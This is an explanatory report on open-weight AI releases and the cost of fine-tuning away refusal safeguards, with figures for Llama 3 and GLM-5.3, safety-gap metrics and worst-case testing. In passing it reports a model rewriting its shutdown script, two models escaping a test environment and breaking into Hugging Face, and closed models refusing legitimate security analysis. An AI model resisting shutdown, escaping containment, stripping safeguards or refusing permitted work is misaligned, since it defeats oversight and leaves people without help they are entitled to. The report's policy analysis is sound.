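# How the Cost of Removing Safeguards Should Count in Decisions to Release AI Model Weights

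## What changes when a model's weights are published

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and people use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The difference matters for safety because developers train and equip their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and anyone with a copy of the weights can undo much of that work. Developers and governments disagree about how much this should count in deciding whether to release a model's weights.

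### Weights and access to them

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them. The program converts a user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many rounds of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To set the weights, the developer trains the model by running it over trillions of words and word fragments, repeatedly making small adjustments to the weights so that the predictions improve. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that governments initiated at a 2023 summit. The finished weights are stored in a file that can be copied for almost nothing.

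Companies give different degrees of access to their models. They keep some models internal and offer others through a chat window or an interface that customers' own software can use. A few companies also let customers adapt a model that stays on the company's servers. Some developers publish weights for download, and the most open releases also include the data and code that produced them. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that include all three, so Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek count only as open-weight. The biggest change for safeguards comes when users can download the weights instead of using the model through a company's interface. A licence may still forbid harmful uses of a downloaded model, but it cannot stop anyone from running it.

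Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Some need specialized hardware, while others fit on a personal device. These models trail the best closed models, but not by much. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that they lag by four to seven months in hacking ability.

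### Three kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping anyone cause harm. Developers can place safeguards around the model, train them into it, or keep dangerous material out of its training data. Publishing the weights affects these three kinds of safeguard very differently.

Safeguards around the model depend on the company running it. The company can screen each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. It can also check who its customers are, watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts. None of these safeguards is in the weights. A developer can publish its filters alongside the model, but anyone who downloads both can run the model without the filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) therefore calls external safeguards trivial to disable.

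DeepSeek published a release policy on December 3, 2026 that takes this into account. The company will now approve hosted service and open release separately, and will test every model without its server-side filters before publishing the weights, according to the trade outlet ChinaTechNews in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). About a week earlier, the research organization Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with filters active.

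Refusal training is the main safeguard inside the model. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and adjusts the weights until the model declines such requests. Since the result sits in the weights, it travels with the download and goes on working for anyone who leaves the model alone. How well it works varies. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai and got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. (The testers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai.)

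Even good refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge intact. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their knowledge in the long first phase of training, and that it is hard to remove later. A model that refuses to answer a question about a pathogen may therefore still contain the answer, and a further change to the weights can reverse the refusal.

If a developer filters texts on, say, dangerous biology out of the training data, the finished model knows little about the subject, and the user has no safeguard to switch off. Somebody who wants the missing capability must supply the knowledge and train the model on it, which is more work than removing the model's refusals. The protection remains after the weights are downloaded, though its strength varies with the subject and with how well the developer filters.

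### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small amount of data. As in the original training, a program runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats the process. Fine-tuning is cheap because the model can already use language and has learned many facts, so a modest set of examples can be enough to change its style, specialty or habits.

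People often fine-tune models for ordinary reasons. Bengio and colleagues mention adapting them to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. But the same procedure can reverse refusal training if someone chooses examples that do so. This can also happen unintentionally. According to Casper and colleagues, even benign fine-tuning can bring out harmful behavior in a model that was fairly safe as released. They count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Among image generators, modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

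Researchers have also undone the safeguards of closed models, through the fine-tuning services that some companies sell. But the company handles the customer's data and keeps the altered model on its own machines, so it has a chance to notice the change and shut the model down. Nobody has that chance when a user alters downloaded weights.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will remove any model's safeguards. If they are right, a developer can at best make removal burdensome, and the useful measure is the removal cost, meaning the money, computing time, skill and lost capability it takes to make a downloaded model stop refusing. A stripped model is a copy whose safeguards have been removed in this way.

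### Why a release is permanent

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released a few months later and that was being downloaded more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to use it, but it could not have changed or withdrawn the copies they had already downloaded.

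Websites that host models can take them down, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to casual misuse. But this does little to stop a determined person, who needs only one surviving copy on another site or somebody's disk. A company can fix a closed model for all its users at once, whereas users of an open-weight model decide for themselves whether to install an update, and an attacker has good reason not to. Software that other developers have built on the model inherits its flaws in the meantime.

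Because published weights can't be recalled, a measured removal cost is best read as a ceiling. The safeguard has to withstand every method that anyone devises for as long as copies exist, but the developer can measure the cost only against methods known on the day of release. Later methods can lower that cost but can hardly raise it. Recently it has fallen. Removing guardrails used to take time and deep expertise, but it became far more accessible and popular over a few months of 2026, according to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

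### What open weights are good for

Despite these difficulties, there is a substantial case for publishing model weights, and parts of it rest on the same features that make safeguards removable.

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internals, modify it and repeat an experiment on exactly the same version years later. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 let independent researchers study safety on a system near the frontier. Outsiders may also find faults that the developer missed, though Bengio and colleagues add that this is not guaranteed.

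Privacy and cost follow from running the model oneself. A hospital or law firm can keep its records on its own machines, and a small company or a university in a poor country can build on a model that it could never have afforded to train. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organizations had signed by August, adds the argument from competition: customers who can run and adapt a model themselves do not depend on one supplier, and rivalry brings prices down. Permanence is an advantage here, because no supplier can withdraw the model from under them. Many of the signatories sell the chips, cloud services and applications that gain from wide use of open models. Commercial interest runs the other way too. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that closed-model companies stand to benefit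 from stricter scrutiny of open ones, which critics such as the Trump administration adviser David Sacks say could amount to regulatory capture. (OpenAI's name is nevertheless on the letter.)

In an *MIT Technology Review* article summarized by *Media Monitor* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says that preventing the mass concentration of power is the clearest argument for open models. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, goes further, presenting such models as the only thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism.

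Safeguards can also hinder legitimate work. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. When Hugging Face investigated, the closed models it tried first refused much of the analysis because their guardrails flagged it as hacking, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*. The company used an open model instead.

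The two camps partly agree. The letter's signatories accept that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a July 2026 company statement that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" and that Anthropic has never sought to ban them. He disagrees with the letter's claims that openness helps people develop safeguards and that broad access favors defenders.

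### The argument from removal cost

What remains in dispute is the capable model, the one that could do real damage in the wrong hands. For that case there is a short argument from the facts about safeguards to a rule about release:

1. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards cheaply.
2. Publishing the model is therefore, in effect, publishing the stripped model.
3. A developer or government should therefore make the release decision about the stripped model.

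It sounds nearly self-evident, and each line can still be contested.

How cheaply a safeguard can be removed depends on the size of the model, the hardware and skill available, how much ability the model loses in the process, and the type of safeguard. Filters around the model cost nothing to bypass, and refusal training usually costs little to remove. Knowledge that the model never acquired is harder to add, and researchers are working on training methods that make refusals harder to remove. If any of these methods hold up on capable models, the argument's first premise is false for those models.

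Even if safeguards are cheap to remove, whether publishing a model "in effect" publishes a version without them depends on who removes them. Many users have neither the skill nor the incentive, as Bengio and colleagues observe, and for them the published model keeps its safeguards. But one capable person can strip a model and share the copy, so that others only have to download it, and the thousands of such copies already in circulation suggest that this is what happens. This matters most for people who go looking for a stripped model. It matters less for harms that arise on impulse or by accident, where a refusal from the ordinary version may be enough. A stripped model also gives an attacker only what the underlying model could already do, so if that is little, the two versions differ more in how they respond than in how dangerous they are.

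The last line is partly established practice. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned copies of it and reported that they did not reach its threshold for high capability. DeepSeek's new tests go less far because they remove the filters around the model but may leave its refusal training intact. Testing a model without its safeguards also doesn't settle what result should block a release. Attackers may already have something just as good, in which case publication adds little, and defenders may gain more from the model than attackers do. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only for an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce, with proven risks weighed against the benefits. Someone who holds that view can agree that safeguards are easy to remove and still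 favor publishing the model.

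## What removal costs and how the cost changes with model size

The argument from removal cost depends on removal being cheap. In 2024 a researcher made a popular open-weight model stop refusing requests using a single AI chip for half an hour. In 2026 a team at Anthropic reportedly spent $4,400 on computing to do the same to a much larger model. Both costs are small compared with the cost of building a model, but the second is more than a thousand times the first. If model size explains the difference, safeguards may be harder to remove from the largest models than experience with small ones suggests. But the higher figure may instead reflect the cost of a careful first attempt.

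### What goes into the cost

Computing is the easiest part of the cost to measure. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, which is one hour of work by one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that most AI runs on. A job of 2,200 GPU-hours takes one chip about three months or 64 chips about a day and a half. If the work divides well among the chips, the rent is about the same either way, so an attacker can finish sooner for little extra money.

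The cost of skilled labor is harder to estimate. Someone has to choose a procedure, get a large model running across many chips and notice when the result is poor. Their time may cost more than the computing, or it may cost nothing if they are a hobbyist.

Trial and error adds to both. A first attempt may leave too many refusals in place or damage the model, so a team adjusts its approach, runs it again and tests the result. Two teams that arrive at the same procedure can report very different totals if one counts only the final run and the other includes the earlier attempts and tests.

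Removing safeguards may also make a model less capable. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) warns that the standard test would give a high score to a model that never refuses but answers every question with gibberish, because the test counts attempts to answer and ignores their quality. A model stripped of its safeguards can also do almost as well as the original on single questions but much worse on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake about 60% of the time, but at 97% per step, that falls to about 22%.

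### What researchers have measured

Developers state a model's size as its number of parameters, or weights. The computing needed to remove refusals fell from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. In 2024, Volkov removed refusals from the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 in one minute and from the 70-billion-parameter version in 30. Both the models and the methods changed over those years, but the models didn't change enough to explain the fall, since the 2023 work used a 13-billion-parameter model. The modified versions of Llama 3 did about as well as the originals on multiple-choice exams. Volkov expected the computing needed to drop by another factor of two to ten in 2025.

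The most detailed figures for a recent model come from tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that the team spent about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400, removing the model's refusals. The modified model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, compared with more than 90% for the original, and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200.

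Both dollar figures work out at $2 per GPU-hour, so they seem to cover only chip rental. Two engineers working for two weeks at $100 an hour would have added $16,000, several times the cost of the computing. The difference between 2,200 and 600 GPU-hours gives a rough idea of how much computing went on trial and error. An experienced team could have skipped almost three quarters of the total, and anyone who learns from the first team's experience starts closer to the lower figure.

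As a competitor of Z.ai, Anthropic has an interest in showing that open-weight safeguards are easy to remove. But it reported its own higher cost as well as the lower estimate, and others quickly removed the safeguards too. Vonk notes that modified copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the release, although Z.ai says it had held the weights back for two weeks to finish its safety evaluation and hardening. By Volkov's account, a high-quality copy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 without its safeguards took 20 days to appear in 2024. Two cases are too few to show a trend, and the early copies of GLM-5.3 may have been worse than Anthropic's, but the newer model's size did not delay removal by much.

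The result on science questions suggests that the model kept its knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about performance on long tasks, where small losses add up. The $4,400 buys reliable compliance, since only the modified model complied every time in Anthropic's simulated attacks. Two techniques that didn't change the weights succeeded in 64% and 92% of attempts, so someone who can tolerate a refusal about a third of the time may not need to pay for removal.

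The table compares these measurements. GPU-hours for Llama 3 are converted from minutes on one chip.

| Model and year | Parameters | What the figure covers | GPU-hours | Computing cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2024 | 8 billion | Established method | 0.08 | Under $0.50 | Volkov |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 8 billion | Faster method | 0.02 | Not stated | Volkov |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 70 billion | Established method | 0.75 | Under $2.50 | Volkov |
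| Llama 3, 2024 | 70 billion | Faster method | 0.5 | Not stated | Volkov |
| GLM-5.3, 2026 | Disputed | Anthropic's work | About 2,200 | About $4,400 | Vonk |
| GLM-5.3, 2026 | Disputed | Estimate for an experienced team | About 600 | About $1,200 | Vonk |

### Why the figures give no scaling law

Extrapolating from these points to the removal cost of the next, larger model is difficult, first because the size of GLM-5.3 is uncertain. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 320 billion parameters for a model under the very permissive MIT licence. But noze's *GLM-5.3* indicates that only the smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, comes under the plain MIT licence, and that the main model carries an extra condition. The 320 billion figure may therefore belong to Flash. The main model has also been reported to have about 750 billion parameters,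 which is consistent with that reading but does not prove it.

Suppose that removal cost rises as a power of model size:

cost = a × Nᵏ

Here N is the number of parameters, and a and k are constants. If k is 1, removing the safeguards from a model ten times as large costs ten times as much, and if k is 2, it costs a hundred times as much. Cost measurements at two model sizes are enough to calculate k, which is the logarithm of the cost ratio divided by the logarithm of the size ratio.

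In Volkov's paper, the established method took 5 minutes on the small Llama 3 and 45 on the large one, which makes k almost exactly 1. The faster method took 1 and 30 minutes, which makes k about 1.6. Both methods were used on the same two models, so the difference in k comes from the method alone. For a model ten times as large, removal would take ten times as long if k is 1 and about forty times as long if k is 1.6.

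Adding GLM-5.3 makes k harder to estimate. Between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and GLM-5.3, k lies anywhere from 2.8 to 5.5, depending on which parameter count, Llama 3 time and GLM-5.3 figure one uses. Doubling a model's size would multiply the removal cost by 7 at the low end of that range and by 45 at the high end.

In ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, the work should grow in proportion to model size if the examples stay the same, because a common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each word fragment processed. Starting from 0.75 GPU-hours at 70 billion parameters, that predicts about 3.4 GPU-hours at 320 billion parameters and 8 at 750 billion. Anthropic's estimate for an experienced team is between 75 and 175 times as high as these predictions.

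Most of the gap must therefore come from something other than size, and several differences could explain it. Volkov timed only the procedure, whereas Anthropic's total appears to include the experiments needed to find one that worked. The teams also used different methods and may have stopped at different points. Getting refusals down to a few percent without harming the model takes more attempts than getting them down to a third. The Llama 3 work fit on a single chip, while a model spread over many chips loses time as they exchange data. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each word fragment, so the total count is a poor guide to the computation involved.

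To measure how cost changes with model size, one team would have to remove the safeguards from several sizes of model in the same family, using the same method and standard of success, and count the failed attempts. Until someone does this, the figures support only modest conclusions. Removing safeguards costs more for larger models, but it cost only a few thousand dollars for one very capable recent model, and the figures give no reason to expect that it will cost millions for the next one.

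### Removal compared with training

An attacker who wants a capable model without safeguards can either strip the safeguards from an existing model or train a new one. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) describes the cost of initial training as prohibitive and points out that publishing the weights lets people fine-tune a model without paying that cost.

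If a leading model costs at least $100 million to train, the $4,400 cost of removal is at most about 1/23,000 of the training cost. GLM-5.3 may have cost much less to train. At a hypothetical $10 million, the removal cost would still be about 1/2,300 of the training cost.

The ratio of fine-tuning compute to training compute shouldn't rise much for larger models, if the rule of thumb holds. Training a model of N parameters on D word fragments takes about 6 × N × D operations, and fine-tuning it on d fragments takes about 6 × N × d. The ratio is therefore d/D, which doesn't depend on the size of the model. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so the ratio tends to fall as models grow. This assumes that a larger model needs no more examples than a small one before it stops refusing. That may be false for models with stronger safeguards, and the published figures aren't enough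 to tell.

The ratio between the cost of removal and the cost of training shows how much an attacker saves by not starting from scratch. It is a poor guide to who can afford removal, which depends on the absolute cost. A removal cost of $1,000 is the same obstacle whether the original model cost $1 million or $1 billion to train.

### The cost of running a stripped model

Removing the safeguards is a one-time expense. After that, each answer requires computing, as it would with the original model, and for a large model that computing soon costs more than the removal did.

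At $2 per GPU-hour, renting eight GPUs costs $384 a day. Twelve days would cost $4,608, which is more than Anthropic spent removing GLM-5.3's safeguards. Small models don't require rented GPUs because they run on a personal computer that the user already owns, but Vonk reports that GLM-5.3's weights fill 141 files and need data-centre hardware.

In one of Anthropic's sessions, GLM-5.3-Flash worked for eight hours on a cybersecurity task that would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's own rates. About 216 such jobs would cost as much as removing the safeguards. The previous model, GLM-5.2, cost roughly half as much to run as the closed models it rivaled, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But private use of a copy without safeguards will often cost more per task than these prices suggest, because a large provider keeps its chips busy by serving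 many customers at once, while a person who rents the same chips alone also pays for idle time.

Running costs limit how much someone can do with a model after removing its safeguards, but they don't protect the safeguards, because running the model costs the same with its refusals intact. This matters for release decisions because a high removal cost would keep most people from ever getting a model without safeguards, while a high running cost would only limit how much they could use one.

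### Who pays for removal

A team has to spend the $4,400 only once to remove a model's safeguards. If it then publishes the modified model, the cost averages $4.40 per user with 1,000 users and 44 cents with 10,000. The users pay nothing, because the team doesn't charge them.

Chan and colleagues separate research that makes fine-tuning cheaper from research that makes it easier to share the cost among more people. Cost sharing is the harder problem for a developer who hopes to make removal expensive, for example through tamper-resistant training. If better safeguards raised the cost of removal for GLM-5.3 tenfold, to $44,000, 1,000 users sharing it would still pay only $44 each. The total would have to reach $1 million to bring their average share to $1,000, and even then one rich or determined group could pay it for everyone else.

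People who remove a model's safeguards need not share the eventual attacker's aims. Some do it because refusals get in the way of fiction or security work, others because they dislike restrictions on principle or find the technical problem interesting. A hobbyist who would never attack anyone can produce the copy that an attacker later downloads. Comparing the removal cost with a typical criminal's budget can therefore mislead, because someone the attacker has never met may have paid for the removal.

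Sharing stripped models has limits, because anyone who downloads one has to trust whoever made it. The copy may have lost much of its ability, and a user who lacks the skill to strip a model may also lack the skill to notice. The first copy to appear may therefore be of little use, and it can take a while for a good one to become known.

In May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models stripped of their safeguards, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* on the website of the radio network Michigan Public. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) put the July number at more than 6,500. The July count used a wider set of labels, so the difference doesn't measure growth over the two months. An earlier study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025),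 examined 8,608 repositories on the site and also found that the number of modified models was growing.

Such counts overstate how many different stripped models are available, because the same one can appear several times, repackaged for different computers. They also don't show how many of the copies are of large models. But the total hardly matters to someone who wants one particular model, since they need only one good copy.

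### Whether size keeps the risk among well-resourced actors

Z.ai and Concordia AI take a more reassuring view of the largest models. Their joint *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides potential users into four tiers. Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on bypasses that others have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single server with public software. Professional teams have the engineering capacity to retrain and optimize a whole model. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data, money and computing comparable to a model development team's.

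According to the framework, open weights do make misuse easier, but running and fine-tuning the largest models takes so much computing power and expertise that this risk is "concentrated among well-resourced actors". Z.ai publishes such models and would benefit if regulators agreed.

The claim seems too strong even for the removal itself. A professional team and many individuals could afford $4,400, which is far below a model developer's budget. Skill is a better argument for the claim, because Anthropic's staff know how to handle large models and a less experienced group might have spent several times as much or failed. Yet someone outside both companies put modified copies of GLM-5.3 online within days.

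The framework also contains the main objection to its own claim. Tse and colleagues write that people with few resources do not have to modify the model themselves, because a professional team or a well-resourced actor can remove its safeguards and release the result for ordinary users to run. The cost of running the model is then the only part of the barrier that everyone still faces.

Renting lowers that barrier a good deal, because nobody has to buy data-centre hardware to use it for an afternoon. Four hours on eight chips cost $64 at the rate above, or $128 if the model needs twice as many chips. Setting up a large model on rented machines still takes some skill, and the rental company can check who its customers are. Tse and colleagues count such checks, and those by the sites that distribute models, among the few controls left after a release.

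A criminal service could handle both the setup and the contact with the rental company. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe predicts a black market in access to open-weight models near the frontier, like the existing markets for malware and stolen passwords. Customers would pay per use, as with a legal provider, to send requests to a seller's copy of a model with its safeguards removed. They would need no chips and little skill, and the seller could keep the hardware busy by serving many of them. This is a forecast, made soon after GLM-5.2 came out. Police could infiltrate or close such a service, and its customers would have to trust a criminal with their plans. But it requires no technical advance, and it would let the lowest of the four tiers use the largest models.

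AI agents may also supply the missing skill. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, running programs and correcting its mistakes. Agents are good at technical work whose results are easy to test, and removing safeguards fits that description. Anthropic's eight-hour session with GLM-5.3-Flash, on a different kind of task, took only 20 minutes of a person's attention. If an agent could do as much of the work of removing safeguards, a person with money but no expertise could do what now takes a skilled developer or a professional team.

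The evidence for this is indirect, because the measured costs come from human specialists, and those studies do not show that a novice with an agent can match them. A closed agent may also refuse to help, and its provider may notice the attempt. Using an open-weight agent already stripped of its safeguards would remove both obstacles. An agent would most likely reduce trial and error. If it had learned from earlier attempts, it could bring a beginner's cost closer to the $1,200 that Anthropic estimates for an experienced team. That would save at most $3,200 on a model like GLM-5.3, but it would matter far more to people who could not have finished the job however much they spent.

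Model size also becomes less of a barrier over time, as smaller models catch up. Volkov compares three models that scored about 68% on a widely used test of general knowledge. The oldest, from 2023, had 65 billion parameters. The other two, from 2024, had 8 billion and 3.8 billion, so the smallest was about one-seventeenth the size of the oldest. Volkov notes that reaching the frontier still took a large model. But a capability that requires a data centre today may later run on an ordinary computer, and then removing the model's safeguards and running it would both cost little.

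George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, went to the opposite extreme from the framework in November 2026, when he told a conference that frontier capability was now available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails, as Stokel-Walker reports. For the largest models, that is an exaggeration as long as they need rented data-centre hardware. Size still limits heavy use, because running a thousand copies of GLM-5.3 for a month takes a great deal of money, whoever removed the safeguards. But a person can run the model for one afternoon without spending nearly as much, so size offers little protection against harms that take only an afternoon.

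### What hosting platforms do about stripped models

Sharing greatly reduces the cost of removal, so the sites where people share models have some power to raise it again, at least for casual users.

Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many other stripped models in place. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page from a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes rules that restrict content designed to gain unauthorized access to systems and content that attempts to generate malicious code. These rules plainly cover a model advertised as a hacking tool. It is harder to say whether they cover a general-purpose model that has merely stopped refusing, since it will write malicious code on request but also has many harmless uses.

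By ConductAtlas' reading, the policy lets Hugging Face restrict a model case by case even if it breaks none of the listed rules, but doesn't define the criteria or the procedure. Uploaders therefore can't predict what will be removed, and outsiders can't tell whether the company is applying its own rules. This lack of clarity has become a more pressing problem since Nvidia bought the platform, as Stokel-Walker observes. Nvidia makes most of its money from AI chips, which people need to run their own models.

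A blanket ban would hinder researchers, who use stripped models to measure what safeguards achieve, and security teams, who use them for work that ordinary models refuse. A platform could restrict such copies to approved users instead of deleting them, which would keep them available for this work but out of reach of people who are merely curious.

How well a ban would work is uncertain. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models that imitated real people, after pressure from payment companies. Civitai had given uploaders notice, which made it easier for users to organize and save the models before they were removed. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face. Tse and colleagues describe a related weakness: when people modify a model and upload it again, the new version often lacks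 the original's restrictions on use.

Large language models might be easier to police than image models because their files are so big. Few volunteers can store hundreds of gigabytes and serve them to thousands of strangers, so the largest models stripped of their safeguards depend more on a major host. But a person who strips a model can sometimes publish only the changes. For Llama 3, Volkov found that the changes fit into a file of less than 100 megabytes, which other people can combine with their own copy of the original. If the same is true of frontier models, a platform that deletes every complete stripped copy but keeps the developer's official release will still host nearly all of what an attacker needs.

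## What an attacker gains by removing safeguards

Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove the safeguards from GLM-5.3. How much that low cost matters depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing. If a model knows no more chemistry than a school textbook, removing its refusals gives an attacker little, so the cost hardly matters. But an attacker may gain a great deal for the same few thousand dollars if the model can break into a company's network by itself. A release decision therefore needs estimates of both the dangerous capabilities the model would have without refusals and the cost of removing those refusals.

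### The safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in usable dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, proposed a way to put a number on it. The team, from the research organization FAR.AI, reasoned that a model is useful to an attacker only if it knows the answer and is also willing to give it. They therefore multiply two rates:

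effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is this product for the stripped model minus the product for the published one.

Accuracy comes from a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are mostly harmless, but someone who can answer them probably knows related things that are dangerous. Models seldom refuse these questions, and refusals don't lower the accuracy score because the researchers count whichever of the four options the model gives the highest probability as its answer. The compliance rate comes from a separate set of openly dangerous requests: 283 about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. Another AI model judges whether each response complied.

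In a hypothetical example, a large model answers 80% of the test questions correctly and complies with 10% of the dangerous requests, so its effective dangerous capability is 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08. After someone removes its safeguards, its accuracy falls to 78% but it complies with 95% of the requests. Its effective dangerous capability rises to 0.74, a safety gap of 0.66. A small model with the same compliance rates and an accuracy of 40% goes from 0.04 to 0.38, a gap of 0.34. Its refusals were just as easy to remove, but its gap is about half as large because the model is less capable.

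Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They tested versions of Llama 3 with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. In the Llama family, the larger models knew more of the biology answers, and compliance rose sharply once the refusals were removed, so the safety gap widened with model size. Larger models cost more to strip of their safeguards, but they also give the attacker more capability.

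The measure has a limit, though, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. If a model already answers nearly every question correctly, a better one can barely score higher. The formula can show that a 70-billion-parameter model has more hidden capability than an 8-billion-parameter one, but it would be poor at comparing two of today's strongest models, even if one were far more dangerous.

### What a multiple-choice test can show

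Dombrowski and colleagues would have preferred a more direct test that used realistic high-risk requests with answers written by experts. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could help attackers. They instead multiplied accuracy by compliance, a substitute that has some odd properties.

One problem with the formula is that it counts lucky guesses as knowledge. With four options per question, a model that knows nothing gets about 25% right. At the compliance rates in the example, that model would have a safety gap of 0.21, even though removing its safeguards would give an attacker nothing. Rescaling accuracy so that guessing counts as zero would turn 40% into 20% and 80% into 73%. The large model would then have more than three and a half times the small one's knowledge instead of twice as much, so the raw formula probably understates how fast the gap grows with size.

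The compliance and accuracy rates also come from different sets of questions. Multiplying them gives the chance of a compliant and correct answer only if the model is equally accurate on the requests it accepts and the ones it refuses. Nobody checks whether the answers a model gives to dangerous requests once its safeguards are removed are true, so it could comply every time and still get the most important details wrong.

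A larger problem is that multiple-choice tests measure little of what it takes to cause harm. Someone trying to make a weapon has to obtain materials, carry out laboratory work and find out why it failed. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, because a model that can't pick the right fact out of four is unlikely to guide a beginner through a difficult project, but one with a perfect score might still be unable to do so.

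*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, adds that the experiments used only two removal methods and deliberately small sets of examples, which may not bring out everything a model can do. The results could therefore underestimate even the gap they are meant to measure.

A release decision should depend on how capable the model is once its safeguards are removed. The gap between the published model and the stripped one only shows how much of that capability the refusals were blocking. A small gap can mean that the model has no dangerous capabilities, or that the published model already does whatever people ask. A developer could even shrink the gap by weakening the refusals.

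### Worst-case testing and gpt-oss

Besides removing refusals, an attacker with suitable examples and enough computing power can train the model to become better at a dangerous task. The safety gap doesn't measure this improvement, because it compares two versions of a model with roughly the same knowledge. Worst-case testing includes it because the developer, before release, modifies a copy of the model as a capable adversary might and measures what the copy can do.

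OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025 along with the gpt-oss models, is the best-known example. OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it collected tasks related to creating biological threats, gave the model access to web browsing, and trained it on the tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. For cybersecurity, it trained the model as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve hidden text.

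OpenAI's closed model o3 scored higher than the maliciously trained gpt-oss. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability in both fields, the level at which its rules call for stronger safeguards. It inferred that gpt-oss was below that level too, even if an attacker retrained it. Compared with other open-weight models, a comparison relevant to marginal risk, the trained gpt-oss might add slightly to what was possible in biology but did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

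This test is much more demanding than asking the finished model dangerous questions and counting refusals. Its conclusion still depends on OpenAI having placed o3 correctly relative to its risk threshold and having trained gpt-oss about as well as a serious attacker would. OpenAI also set the threshold, did the training and wanted to release the model, so it had reason to accept a result below the threshold.

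The design also does not show how much of the danger comes from each step. A tester could find out by measuring the model as published, then with its refusals removed, then after training on the dangerous subject, and finally with tools such as a web browser. If the score jumps when the refusals are removed, the removal cost is close to the full cost of obtaining the capability. If most of the improvement comes from the later training, an attacker also needs expertise, suitable data and more computing power, so the removal cost understates the full cost.

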